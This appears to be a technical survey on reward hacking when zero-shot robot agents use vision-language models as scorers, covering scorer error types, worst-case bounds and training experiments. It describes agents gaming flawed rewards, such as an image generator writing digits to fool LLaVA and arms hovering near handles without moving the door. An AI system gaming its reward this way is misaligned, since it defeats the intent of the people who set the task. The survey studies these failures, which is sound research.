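Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derived this expression in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and trained policies to maximise it. Even a correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, can still give a negative guarantee. If a policy spends its time evenly in 1% of the data, where the proxy averages 3 standard deviations above its mean, the guarantee is $2.7-0.436\times\sqrt{90}$, or about −1.4, so the true reward may lie well below the average of the data. If the policy spreads over 10% of the data instead, with an average proxy of 2, the guarantee is about +0.8. There is no guarantee for states that never occur in the data, since the correlation does not restrict the reward there.

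The expression treats the policy as a distribution over states, so it also applies to zero-shot agents, with the training data in place of the base policy and the reconstructed reward in place of the proxy. Following an instruction such as "kneel" weakens the guarantee, because a robot that kneels all the time concentrates on a small part of its training data. However, the result describes a worst case, in which $W$ is as unfavourable as possible in those states, and does not predict that this will happen.

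Liu and colleagues also consider a restricted case in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out the strangest worst cases. Policies trained under this assumption did best against the worst rewards of that form, but they did less well when the true reward used features missing from training. The assumption may not hold for zero-shot agents. It concerns the true reward, and a person's intention may lie outside the feature span even though the agent's reconstructed reward is always a weighted sum of features.

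### Does a fixed set of policies limit exploitation?

There are fairly strong reasons to think so. A zero-shot agent has no feedback loop for finding the scorer's errors, and least squares nearly removes an isolated false positive. The policies may also have built-in limits. For example, Meta Motivo's pull towards recorded human motion should keep it closer to familiar states and so reduce $\chi^2$ in the expression above.

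Pretraining optimises each policy as far as it can for some reward in the span, whether or not that reward is correct, so the policies do not act conservatively when the reward is wrong.

Many different rewards share the same task vector $z$. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) proves that if pretraining maximises average performance over a distribution of rewards, the ideal policy for a given $z$ is fully optimal for the average of all the rewards that lead to that $z$. The policy therefore does not hedge between them. If the rewards resemble white noise, with no relation between one state and the next, this average is exactly the projected reward $\varphi^\top z$. The result holds even when the calculation of $z$ is noisy. An objective that also penalised variation between rewards could favour hedging.

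A fixed set of policies can even create errors that the scorer never made. If the inference dataset in the three-state example omits the fallen state, and the scorer correctly gives standing 0 and kneeling 1, the regression fits both scores perfectly with $z=(0, 1.25)$. But the fallen state has features $(0,1)$, so its reconstructed reward is 1.25, higher than that of kneeling. The agent therefore falls over, much as it would if it were exploiting a scorer error, because the regression extrapolated to a state that was never scored.

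The fixed set restricts which scoring errors can matter, but not how competently the agent acts on the errors that remain. The restriction also weakens as the agent's features improve. A larger span reduces the reconstruction error because it can express more intended rewards, but it can also express more scoring errors.

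## Tests of how accurately vision-language models score behaviour

Scoring errors do the most damage to a zero-shot agent when they follow a pattern that the agent's features can express. To find the patterns in real scorers' errors, researchers ask a model to score images or videos in which they already know the robot's progress on its task, then compare the scores with that progress. No agent acts on the scores in these tests. The models make five main kinds of mistake: assuming success, missing setbacks and the direction of motion, reacting to the background, using too narrow a range of scores, and inventing progress. Most of the tests use videos of robot arms, whereas a zero-shot agent needs a separate score for each of thousands of stored states.

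### Single images and pairs of images

The small benchmark in *Reward-Zero* comes close to that use, because it scores one picture at a time. It has six simulated episodes from five tasks, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. Each episode supplies four frames, at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion, which gives 18 steps forward in total. A scorer gets a step right if its output rises by more than 0.001. The first scorer uses CLIP directly:

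$$\Phi(s)=0.7\cos(\text{image},\text{goal sentence})-0.3\cos(\text{image},\text{first image})$$

The second term lowers the score of frames that still look like the start. In the other method, a small generative model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, describes each frame in words, and a text encoder compares the description with the goal sentence. CLIP got 13 of the 18 steps right, and the best caption prompts got 12. That difference is too small to rank the two methods, and neither is far above chance, since random guessing would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty. CLIP did better on large changes, and its score rose from the first frame to the last in all six episodes.

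The methods differ more clearly in speed. CLIP takes about 5 milliseconds per frame and the caption method about 2 seconds, so scoring 10,000 stored states would take about 50 seconds with CLIP and five and a half hours with captions. However, the CLIP formula rewards any change from the first image, and a humanoid that falls over differs from its standing start at least as much as one that kneels.

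Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, instead asked models which of two images was closer to the goal. They tested 100 pairs for each of ten simulated tasks, and the second image was closer in half of the pairs, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored between 70% and 91% depending on the task, and GPT-4.1 nano between 60% and 81%. Both models are now old. Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Asking GPT-4.1 nano to describe both images first raised its accuracy from 50% to 81% at judging whether a cube was nearer a hole, but lowered it from 84% to 60% on a soccer task.

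CLIP scored between 47% and 67% on nine of the tasks and 7% on the tenth, opening a drawer. That score is far below chance, so CLIP nearly always gave the wrong answer on that task. Random guesses would harm a zero-shot agent much less, because random errors largely average out over thousands of states. Reversed scores give a task vector that points the opposite way, so the agent would act to keep the drawer shut.

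### Scores that depend on the rest of the video

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced Generative Value Learning, an early attempt to score whole videos. The researchers showed 30 frames from a video to Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each. When the frames were in order, the percentages rose steadily whatever the robot did. The researchers therefore kept the first frame in place and shuffled the rest, so that the model could not judge progress from a frame's position.

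The method was tested on 1,000 videos from 50 robot datasets and on 500 videos of harder two-armed tasks. The measure was the rank correlation between the scores and the true order of the frames, which should be near 1 for a successful demonstration. The average was 0.74 on RT-1, a large dataset of robot-arm demonstrations. On the two-armed tasks, the median was 0.12, or 0.37 when the prompt included one worked example.

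When the same model scored each RT-1 frame on its own, the correlation fell from 0.74 to −0.08, which counts against scoring stored states one by one. Newer models may do better. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes newer models in its benchmark but doesn't show whether they do, because it gave its general-purpose models either two frames or a whole sequence.

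Scoring states in clips breaks task inference's assumption that a score depends only on the state. A model that receives a whole clip can give the same state different scores in different clips. Least squares then fits roughly the average of those scores, which is harmless only if the differences are unrelated to the state.

### Assumed success

Some scorers give high marks because an instruction came with the video, whether or not the robot carried it out. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, with the instruction "unfold the shirt", and asked for a reward at every time step. The model wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed between frames and rescaled the results to between 0 and 1. This program rewards any movement. It would give the reversed video essentially the same values in reverse order, so it cannot distinguish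 folding from unfolding.

Their remedy, Describe & Assess, splits the work into separate calls to a model:

1. The first call lists the objects in the scene, including ones that have nothing to do with the task.
2. The second call gets the video and this list, but not the instruction, and describes what happens in each frame.
3. The third call gets the instruction and the descriptions, but not the video. It writes down what the scene would look like if the task were complete, and then scores each description against that.

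The second call never receives the instruction, so the instruction cannot bias its description. Without the instruction, however, the description might leave out something important, such as the title of the book that the robot was supposed to pick up. The list of objects is meant to prevent this.

Memmel and colleagues tested the method on 54 videos of a two-armed robot, half of them failures. They measured how well the final scores ranked the videos, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.67 with the method and 0.44 when asked directly, while Generative Value Learning reached 0.27. The method reached 0.79 with GPT-6 Astra.

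Withholding the instruction does not help by itself. On an outside benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.49 when asked directly and 0.56 when it first wrote down what success would look like. Adding descriptions made without the instruction lowered the score to 0.46 when the list of objects was also withheld, but raised it to 0.63 when the list was provided. The total gain is 0.26 in the paper's text but 0.14 in its table. With Gemini 4 Argon, the full method did no better than asking directly on that benchmark, though it still helped on the 54 videos. Memmel and colleagues suspect Google had trained the model on the benchmark's data.

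One reason models score failed attempts as successes is that robot datasets contain few failures. For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created artificial failures by pairing videos of successes with different instructions or cutting the videos short. They tested 22 models on 2,831 videos, each with a human-checked grade from 1 to 5. Their 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest average error, 0.67 grades, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5. When they trained a smaller version without the artificial failures, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

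How common the problem still is depends on the scorer and the test. *TOPReward* (2026) scores a video by the probability that a model assigns to the answer "True" when asked whether the video matches an instruction. In its own test, with 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, a random success outscored a random failure 94% of the time with one model and 97% with a larger one. Liang and colleagues got a much worse result for the same method on failures in which the robot made the right motion without the right effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper, or put an object in the wrong place. At least half of these failures scored as high as a typical success. The *TOPReward* test used a special score that combined several prompts with a direct yes-or-no question, which may explain part of the difference.

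VLAC, a model trained to judge robot videos, also gave at least half of these failures the score of a typical success. Yet in *Robometer* (2026) it often flagged successful attempts as failures. Both findings can hold because a scorer that separates success from failure poorly can err in either direction, depending on where the experimenter sets the threshold. GPT-6.1 Sol gave few failures such high scores, so the best 2026 models mostly avoid this problem when scoring finished videos.

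An agent that fits its reward to thousands of scores can tolerate assumed success if it raises every state's score by the same amount. This is a constant offset, with the mixed effects described earlier. Uneven increases are worse because they can shift the task vector towards the wrong outcome, as with crouching and kneeling. This happens, for example, if a box beside the shelf scores nearly as high as a box on the shelf.

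Describe & Assess should reduce such errors, and it is affordable at this scale. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it costs about 3.5 cents and takes about 24 seconds per video. Scoring 10,000 states in eight-frame clips would therefore cost about \$44 and take a little over eight hours if the calls ran one after another.

### Missed setbacks and the direction of motion

A good score should fall when a robot loses progress, for example by knocking over what it has just stacked. Liang and colleagues tested this with 27 scorers on 1,117 videos of real robots. They marked each moment when the robot completed or lost part of its task, and checked whether the scores rose or fell to match from one second to the next. About nine in ten of the marked changes were gains, so a scorer can do well on average without ever detecting a setback.

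The table shows some of their results for single-camera videos. The first column of numbers is the correlation between scores and elapsed time in successful videos, the second is how well final scores rank attempts by completion, and the third is the share of setbacks at which the score fell.

| Scorer | Elapsed time | Final ranking | Setbacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clock, ignoring the video | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
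| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 24% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.89 | 0.60 | 20% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% |

The clock gets a perfect correlation with elapsed time, so this measure, which Ma and colleagues introduced, cannot show that a scorer has understood the task. The other two columns measure separate abilities. GPT-6.1 Sol ranks finished attempts well but detects only a quarter of the setbacks along the way. Showing it two frames at a time instead of the whole sequence raised that share to 36%, but the proportion of its reported setbacks that were real fell from three quarters to a third.

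General-purpose models detected a dropped object fairly often but were much worse at detecting an object put in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues point out that a drop looks like a setback, whereas a wrong placement looks like progress unless the scorer checks it against the instruction. Models from 2026 still often miss setbacks.

A zero-shot agent avoids part of this problem if the scorer rates each state separately, because earlier frames can't inflate the score. If the scorer rates clips, it may give high scores to whatever comes late in them. Suppose the stored recordings start with a standing humanoid and tend to end with it on the floor. Fallen states would then get high scores for "kneel", an error that the agent's features can easily express. Cutting the clips at random points would make a state's position in its clip mostly random, so the error would behave more like noise,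 which least squares largely removes.

Scoring each frame separately makes instructions that involve movement harder to score accurately. A single frame of a humanoid walking forwards looks much like one of it walking backwards, so both get similar scores. If the dataset contains equal amounts of both, any features that have opposite values for the two directions cancel out when the agent computes its task vector. The resulting vector represents a walking posture with no direction of travel.

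### Background and camera position

None of these studies changed only the background, so the evidence on background cues is indirect. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5's average error ranged from 0.28 grades on one source dataset to 1.37 on another. The datasets differ in robots and tasks as well as scenery and camera angle, so the scenery may not explain the difference in error.

There is better evidence that the choice of camera affects scores. Some of the scorers that Liang and colleagues tested accept several views of the same event, one of them the main view. Changing which camera supplied the main view altered these scorers' judgements of whether the robot was making progress more often than rerunning the same input did. Models from 2026 are therefore still sensitive to the camera, at least those built for robots.

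Much of this is avoidable when the stored states come from a simulator. The simulator can render every state with the same floor, lighting and camera angle, so these cues add about the same amount to every score. But the robot's position in the room still changes, and the agent's features may well include it. If the scorer gives higher scores to pictures with the robot near the centre, the agent may walk to that spot instead of kneeling where it is. A camera that follows the robot would remove most of this effect.

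### Narrow score range

CLIP's scores barely change when the important object is small. In the peg task from *Reward-Zero*, the peg is about 2 centimetres long and covers roughly 7 pixels of CLIP's input image, so it fits inside one of the 32-by-32-pixel patches that CLIP processes. Generative models can also repeat one answer regardless of the input. In Chen and colleagues' test, Gemma 3 scored exactly 50% on seven of the ten tasks, the same score a model would get by always giving the same answer.

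Current generative models can use a scale from 0 to 100, so the problem is less widespread than it was. Models that output only a few grades still have it. For example, the RoboReward model that Liang and colleagues tested left its score unchanged on about three quarters of the one-second steps.

Scoring many states reduces the effect of random error. Suppose the scores for kneeling and standing differ by 0.02 on average, while each score has a random error of about 0.05. The error hides the difference in a single picture. But a fit with 50 features to 10,000 scores keeps only about $\sqrt{50/10{,}000}$, or 7%, of the random error, which is 0.0035 and well below 0.02. The fit can't remove a constant offset, though, or recover a difference that is missing from the scores, as may be the case with the peg.

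### Invented progress

A scorer can also report things that did not happen. In *Reward-Zero*, the captioning model described a peg as partially inserted while it was still lying on the table. When the goal was phrased as a command, such as opening a drawer by its handle, the captions repeated the goal's wording even before the robot had started. With a stricter prompt, the model had to list only visibly completed actions and answer "No actions completed" if it was unsure. It gave that answer for every frame, and the method got none of the 18 steps right.

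Some 2026 models still report progress when the video does not show the task. Liang and colleagues included some videos from cameras that showed nothing relevant. Most of the scorers that compared two frames reported progress on these videos, while general-purpose models that received the whole sequence correctly kept their scores nearly constant. None of the 27 scorers could indicate that a video provided too little evidence for a score.

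This error could matter a lot to a zero-shot agent, because hidden views do not occur at random. If a kneeling humanoid is hard to recognise from behind, and the scorer counts such unclear pictures as successes, then the false positives all show the robot with its back to the camera. The agent's features may include the direction it faces, so its task vector would partly encode facing away from the camera. Adding cameras is a fairly easy remedy in simulation. Liang and colleagues found that, for all five scorers with separate inputs for each camera, a poor main view plus two others gave better results than a good view alone.

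### States that ordinary videos leave out

All these tests use fairly ordinary behaviour, mostly from people demonstrating a task or trained policies attempting it. Even a large test of this kind gives little information about rare mistakes. If a scorer made no errors on 2,831 randomly chosen videos, the usual 95% upper bound on its error rate would still be about one in 940. An optimiser that tries millions of states can find errors much rarer than that.

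Lee and colleagues trained simulated robot arms with reward models of varying quality and found that a model's accuracy on ordinary held-out videos correlated strongly with the success of the resulting policy ($r=0.83$). However, their method adjusted a policy already trained on demonstrations, which probably kept the robots close to familiar behaviour. Liang and colleagues argue that the accuracy a scorer needs grows with the optimisation pressure on it. Choosing the best of several finished videos only requires ranking them correctly, whereas training a policy on the scores will steer it towards cases where motion or appearance misleads the scorer.

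For a zero-shot agent, the scorer rates images from the inference dataset, which may come from undirected exploration and contain many pictures of a humanoid falling or lying in a tangle. None of these tests used images from such a dataset. A developer could measure a scorer's errors on the same distribution that the regression uses by having people label a few hundred of the stored states. That check would still miss errors on any states that the policy reaches but the dataset lacks.

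## Training experiments that exposed exploits of vision-language rewards

Researchers find scoring errors that accuracy tests miss by training an agent on a scorer's rewards and separately measuring true success. The usual sign of an exploit is that the reward rises while success stays flat. Most of these experiments include a feedback loop that zero-shot agents lack, so the results apply to zero-shot agents only where the scorer already makes the same error on stored states.

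### High scores for an unfinished task

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg (the Assemble-Nut task). The scorer was Qwen3-VL-8B, a generative model with 8 billion parameters. At every time step, it received the instruction and five frames from the episode so far, and answered 1 if the robot had completed the task and 0 if not. The learning algorithm first trained one policy to copy demonstrations, then a second by trial and error. At each step, the agent took whichever policy's action had the higher estimated value.

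Over five training runs the scored reward rose, but the agent never put the nut on the peg.

The scorer's errors were visible before training. On clips from three successful demonstrations, it gave a score of 1 to 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg and 0.6% of those in which it was. Unfinished states therefore earned about nine times as much reward on average as finished ones, so an agent would probably have lost reward by learning to place the nut. Gumbsch and colleagues report that the model often detected success too early, for instance when the robot had only just picked the object up.

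### Rewriting the instruction

The proposed remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and searches for a better instruction before training starts. It needs a few demonstrations, three per task in simulation and ten on a real robot. A 100-frame demonstration yields 100 clips, which all start at the first frame and each end at a different frame. Each clip has a label for whether the task is complete at its end.

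A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five clips that the scorer misjudged. It then proposes a new instruction, which the method keeps if it raises

$$\mathrm{TNR}+0.01\,\mathrm{TPR}.$$

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that score 0, and TPR is the share of finished clips that score 1. With these weights, cutting the false positive rate by one percentage point adds as much to the total as raising TPR from 0 to 1. An instruction that makes the scorer always answer 0 earns 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search rarely recovers after finding such an instruction. The method therefore runs ten separate searches of 100 steps each and keeps the best result.

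| Task | False positives, before | False positives, after | Successes recognised, before | Successes recognised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can into its container | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Nut onto peg (Assemble-Nut) | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Square nut onto square peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |

The zeros apply to the same clips that guided the search. Those clips all come from successful demonstrations, so the scorer may still give false positives for failures that look different.

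The new instructions list visible conditions. The one for the can requires the robot to have let go and stopped moving, which rules out the moment of pick-up. Other instructions describe the scene incorrectly but still work. One calls a blue stick red, and another, for closing a box with its lid, requires the box to be off the table. They probably work because they fit how the model tends to respond to that scene, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn that they could fail if the visual conditions change.

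In the main experiments, the scorer judged each episode once, at the end. The optimised instructions raised success on MetaWorld, the benchmark that includes Assemble-Nut, by up to 40%. Agents trained on the true reward peaked at about 60–80%. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the new instruction gave 20% higher success than the original after about 100 episodes and roughly matched training on the true reward. "True" success here meant that the gripper had reached the right position, which is a proxy for the pot being covered.

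RoboReward had the lowest average error on its own benchmark of graded robot videos, but it produced no useful policies in this setup. Rescaling its scores did not help. Gumbsch and colleagues suspect that it transfers poorly from real-robot videos to simulated images. If so, the same problem could affect zero-shot agents, since their stored states often come from a simulator.

### The humanoid results of 2023

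Rocamonde and colleagues got much better results three years earlier with a weaker scorer. They trained a simulated humanoid on CLIP's cosine scores for 10 million steps per task and kept the version of each policy with the highest CLIP reward. One of the researchers watched 100 attempts per task and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time.

The humanoid succeeded in every attempt at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible because the simulated feet are round. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not distinguish the two arm poses from ordinary standing. If so, the agent failed at them because the reward gave it little reason to move its arms,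 rather than because it found a strange posture that scored highly.

The results depended heavily on how the simulation looked. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the humanoid knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. In a simpler task, driving a car up a hill, training failed until the researchers added textures to the hill and the car.

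Model size mattered even more. Three smaller CLIP models gave 0% success at kneeling, while the largest gave 100%, in two training runs each. Yet the match between scores and human labels, which Rocamonde and colleagues measured with the EPIC distance, improved smoothly with size. For a task with a fixed goal, this distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores and the true reward. Because success jumped suddenly while the correlation rose steadily, the correlation cannot be used to predict when a scorer will be good enough.

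From this trend they expected larger and more capable models to overcome most of CLIP's limitations. They expected some problems to remain, because a sentence can leave out part of what a person wants and a model can generalise poorly from it, so they recommended independent monitoring of agents trained this way.

### What became of that expectation

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an emulated Android phone. The agents learned only from CLIP scores, but the researchers also recorded the true reward. The two rose together, with a steady gap between them, and no exploit appeared within the training budget. Increasing the size of the reward model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters gave more accurate rewards and better agents.

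The design of this reward may have helped. It compared how well the image matched the goal with how well it matched other possible goals, rather than using the raw cosine, and gave a reward of 1 only if the resulting probability passed a threshold. This comparison largely cancels out whatever all the goals have in common, such as the look of the house. The episode also ended with the first reward, so an agent could not stay in a wrongly scored state and be rewarded again.

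Later results are less favourable. When Gumbsch and colleagues replaced their 8-billion-parameter scorer with one four times larger on two tasks, the trained policies were no better or even worse. Asking the scorer for written reasoning, adding an example demonstration and showing the full video all made the policies worse too. The researchers suggest that longer inputs make the judgement harder for the model.

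The tasks had also changed, from kneeling to putting a nut on a peg. Kneeling is a whole-body pose that a single picture can show, so a picture that scores highly for it is usually close to correct. Putting a nut on a peg depends on a small object, while the arm fills much more of the image. None of these training experiments used the strongest models of late 2026 as scorers, so the expectation has not been fully tested. The available results suggest that larger models are better at recognising poses, but that other changes, such as a more exact instruction, matter more for handling objects.

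### Rewards for looking nearly right

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested object handling on ten MetaWorld tasks, such as opening a door or pushing a block. Agents trained only on scores from Rocamonde and colleagues' method completed none of them, with or without the baseline sentence.

When the task was to open a door, the robot arm's gripper moved to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. When the task was to close a window, the gripper approached the window but again did not touch the handle. The score reflected roughly where the arm should be, but not whether the door or window had moved.

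A vision-language reward can also hurt performance when it only supplements a correct one. Agents that received just the true reward, which was 1 on success and 0 otherwise, succeeded 37% of the time on average. When Fu and colleagues added a reward from LIV, a vision-language model built for robotics, at one twentieth of its full value, average success fell to 28%. Success on the door task fell from 50% to 0%, although on a simple reaching task it rose from 60% to 80%. With CLIP in place of LIV, the average was 38%, about the same as with no added reward. Each task had five training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

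Their method, FuRL, adjusts the model's embeddings during training so that frames from successful attempts score higher than frames from failures. It also periodically hands control to a second agent, trained only on the true reward, which helps when the first agent gets stuck. Average success rose to 76%. However, the method needs the true reward to identify successful attempts, and a person who types an instruction to a zero-shot agent has no such reward to provide. Fu and colleagues also doubted that more model capacity alone would remove these inaccuracies.

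In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found similar errors in games. They used the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter, and Minigrid, where the agent must visit objects in a given order. All three games rarely give rewards of their own. They added a reward from CLIP-like scorers, which they had trained on expert play, and compared it with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The scores below are comparable only within a column.

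| Extra reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Vision-language, current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Vision-language, recent changes | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Current frame, corrected | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Current frame, corrected, plus novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Without correction, agents trained with either vision-language reward did worse than agents given no extra reward, though only slightly worse in Montezuma. In that game, the agents received rewards over large parts of the map, even for falling off cliffs. They also tended to repeat easy actions, such as moving in a particular direction, and neglected those that needed good timing.

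The vision-language reward models made related errors before any agent had trained on their scores. They still gave high scores when Huang and colleagues played recordings backwards, put "do not" in front of instructions, or showed only the first half of a two-part task.

### False positives and missed successes

Huang and colleagues also tested whether false or missing rewards do more damage by altering a perfect scorer in two ways. One version left out the reward at some of the sub-goals. The other kept all of those rewards and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at some other locations on the map. The false rewards hurt the agents more. They argue that a false reward makes an agent overestimate its progress, whereas a missing one leaves its estimate conservative. They acknowledge that their tasks may exaggerate the difference because they require long searches for rare rewards.

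A zero-shot agent does not search for rewards, so this explanation does not apply to it. In a least-squares fit, scoring a state 1 too high shifts the task vector by the same amount as scoring it 1 too low. False positives are still the greater danger when successes are rare, because they can occur in far more states. In the earlier example with 100 kneeling states, a 1% error rate in both directions would produce 99 false positives and only one missed success.

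This supports Demo2Reward's choice to miss more successes in exchange for fewer false positives. For the can, the new instruction misses about a third of the successes. This does little harm if the misses are random, but it shifts the task vector if the missed successes all show the can from one side.

Only one of the three parts of the corrected reward in the table would help a zero-shot agent. The first part gives a reward only when the similarity passes a threshold, which Huang and colleagues set from correct examples. A single pass over stored states could apply the same threshold. The second part gives the reward only once, but a reward that depends only on the current state can't take earlier rewards into account. The third part shrinks the reward for an instruction that the agent has recently satisfied too often. During training, this weakens an exploit as it spreads. In a single pass,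 it multiplies all the scores for an instruction by the same number, so the best policy does not change.

### Numbers written into the picture

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes training an image generator on prompts that specify a number of animals, with rewards based on LLaVA, a generative vision-language model. The generator learned to write text in the picture that LLaVA interpreted as the number, instead of drawing the right number of animals. Security researchers call this a typographic attack. The paper shows example pictures but does not measure how often the generator drew the correct number. It adds that no general method for preventing such over-optimisation existed at the time.

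An image generator controls every pixel, so it can produce kinds of pictures that nobody would think to test. A simulated humanoid controls only its joints and cannot write text in the scene, so its exploits must consist of poses and movements. This narrows the search for exploits considerably, though the agents that fell off cliffs found a reward error they could exploit with only a few buttons.

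### Training on stored data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on a fixed set of recordings. It is the closest of these methods to a zero-shot agent, because the scorer can rate the recordings once and never has to score the new policy's behaviour. Unlike a zero-shot agent, though, offline training fits a new policy to the scored reward over many updates, so the policy can follow details of that reward that a zero-shot agent's features would smooth away.

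*Reward Generation via Large Vision-Language Model in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Luu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of this kind called RG-VLM. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, scored recordings of simulated household tasks. It received eight transitions at a time, combined into one image, with the robot's actions listed in text. It first described how each action affected the task, then scored each action from 0 to 10. The researchers trained policies on about 73,000 recordings and tested them on 100 tasks with one to six parts, measuring the share of each task the agent completed.

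The training reward combined the Gemini scores with a reward of 1 at the end of each recording. The resulting policies completed 1.12 to 3.15 times as much as policies trained on the scores of other vision-language methods, including CLIP. Part of the gain came from the final reward, since the combination did 1.14 times as well as the Gemini scores alone. When the agent started from a random position, performance fell by 39%, compared with 50% for policies trained on the final reward only.

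No exploit appeared, but the test made one unlikely because every recording ends with its instruction carried out. Even an action that wrongly gets a high score is therefore part of a successful attempt. An inference dataset from undirected exploration contains mostly states unrelated to the instruction, so false positives there would lead the agent away from the instructed task.

In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by including recordings in which the task was not completed. A language model turns the instruction into a reward machine, a small diagram showing the stages of the task, the events that lead from one stage to the next, and the reward for each move. A vision-language model, Gemma-4-31B, then answers simple questions about the stored images, such as whether the drawer is open. It labels the recordings once, and the same answers are used for every task.

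The table shows the success rate in a simulated scene with a robot arm, a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube. "Single question" means the model judged from the full instruction whether the robot had completed the task.

| Task | Imitation only | Single question | Reward machine, model's labels | Reward machine, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
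| Close and lock both | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Cube into drawer | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Cube into drawer, open window | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

On three of the four tasks, the model's labels worked as well as the true ones, even though some of the model's labels were poor. When asked whether the window was fully open, the model was right only 59% of the time, less than the 64% it would have scored by always answering "no".

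The method copes with such labels by keeping a probability for every stage and updating it using the model's known error rates and physical constraints, for example that a locked drawer cannot open. When Parac and colleagues instead treated every answer as correct, success fell to 0.59 on the opening task and 0.16 on the closing task. To measure the error rates, someone must supply true labels for some recordings. The experimenters also used true success to choose which version of each policy to report, so the results are somewhat better than a user without that information could expect.

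Even the failure on the closing task was partly due to the learning algorithm. With a different offline algorithm, the same rewards gave a success rate of 0.92 instead of 0.53, although that algorithm did worse on both cube tasks. A low success rate can therefore mean that the learning method copes poorly with the particular errors in the rewards. Similarly, when a zero-shot agent fails because its pretrained policy is poor, evaluators may wrongly blame the scorer.

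### Random label errors

Parac and colleagues also measured the effect of label noise directly. They took correct labels from a small grid world and flipped each one with a fixed probability. In one task, the agent had to visit six coloured objects in an order that depended on their colours.

| Labels flipped | Success, every label trusted | Success, with stage probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
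| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.52 |

A reward machine has memory, which explains why this result seems to contradict the earlier finding that least squares removes nearly all random error. An episode has about 47 steps with five labels each, so flipping 2% of the labels produces about five errors per episode. One error can move the reward machine to the wrong stage, where it may remain until the episode ends. A zero-shot agent that computes one task vector from thousands of independent scores avoids this problem because it doesn't track stages.

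Part of the damage came after training, because the experimenters also flipped labels at the same rate while the finished policy was running. A zero-shot agent would face this problem if its instruction had several stages and a vision-language model decided when each one was complete. Estimating the error rate helps only if the estimate is reasonable. With 5% of the labels flipped, assuming a rate of 10% reduced success to zero, while assuming 2.5% did no harm.

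### Which exploits need many rounds

An exploit takes many rounds of training to develop if the initial data lacks the states that trigger it. This is clearest with the written numbers, where a generator has to produce something like a digit by chance, receive a slightly higher reward and then improve its lettering over many updates. The same weakness would have no effect if the scorer rated a fixed collection of ordinary pictures, because none of them would contain the text.

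Training revealed the reward errors behind several of the robot failures, but finding them did not require such a search. Qwen3-VL-8B ranked unfinished states above finished ones even in successful demonstrations of the nut task. Fu and colleagues plotted the scores along an expert's attempt to press a button and found that the scores did not reliably track the expert's progress.

The door task shows how a single pass could lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the inference dataset contains an arm moving in front of a door that is nearly always closed, and the scorer gives higher scores when the gripper is near where it would end up after opening the door. The least-squares fit then predicts the score from the gripper's position and captures little about the door, which hardly ever moves in the data. Given the resulting task vector, a well-trained zero-shot agent will immediately move its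 gripper to that position.

Falling off cliffs is an intermediate case. Exploratory recordings of Montezuma's Revenge probably contain many falls, so a single pass could pick up the error. But the number of falls in the recordings is fixed, whereas the feedback loop in ordinary training makes falls more common.

A single pass can also fail because the scorer gives no reward. With the original instruction for pulling a box with a stick, the scorer gave every demonstration clip a 0. If it did the same on an inference dataset, the task vector would be zero and would not identify any behaviour.

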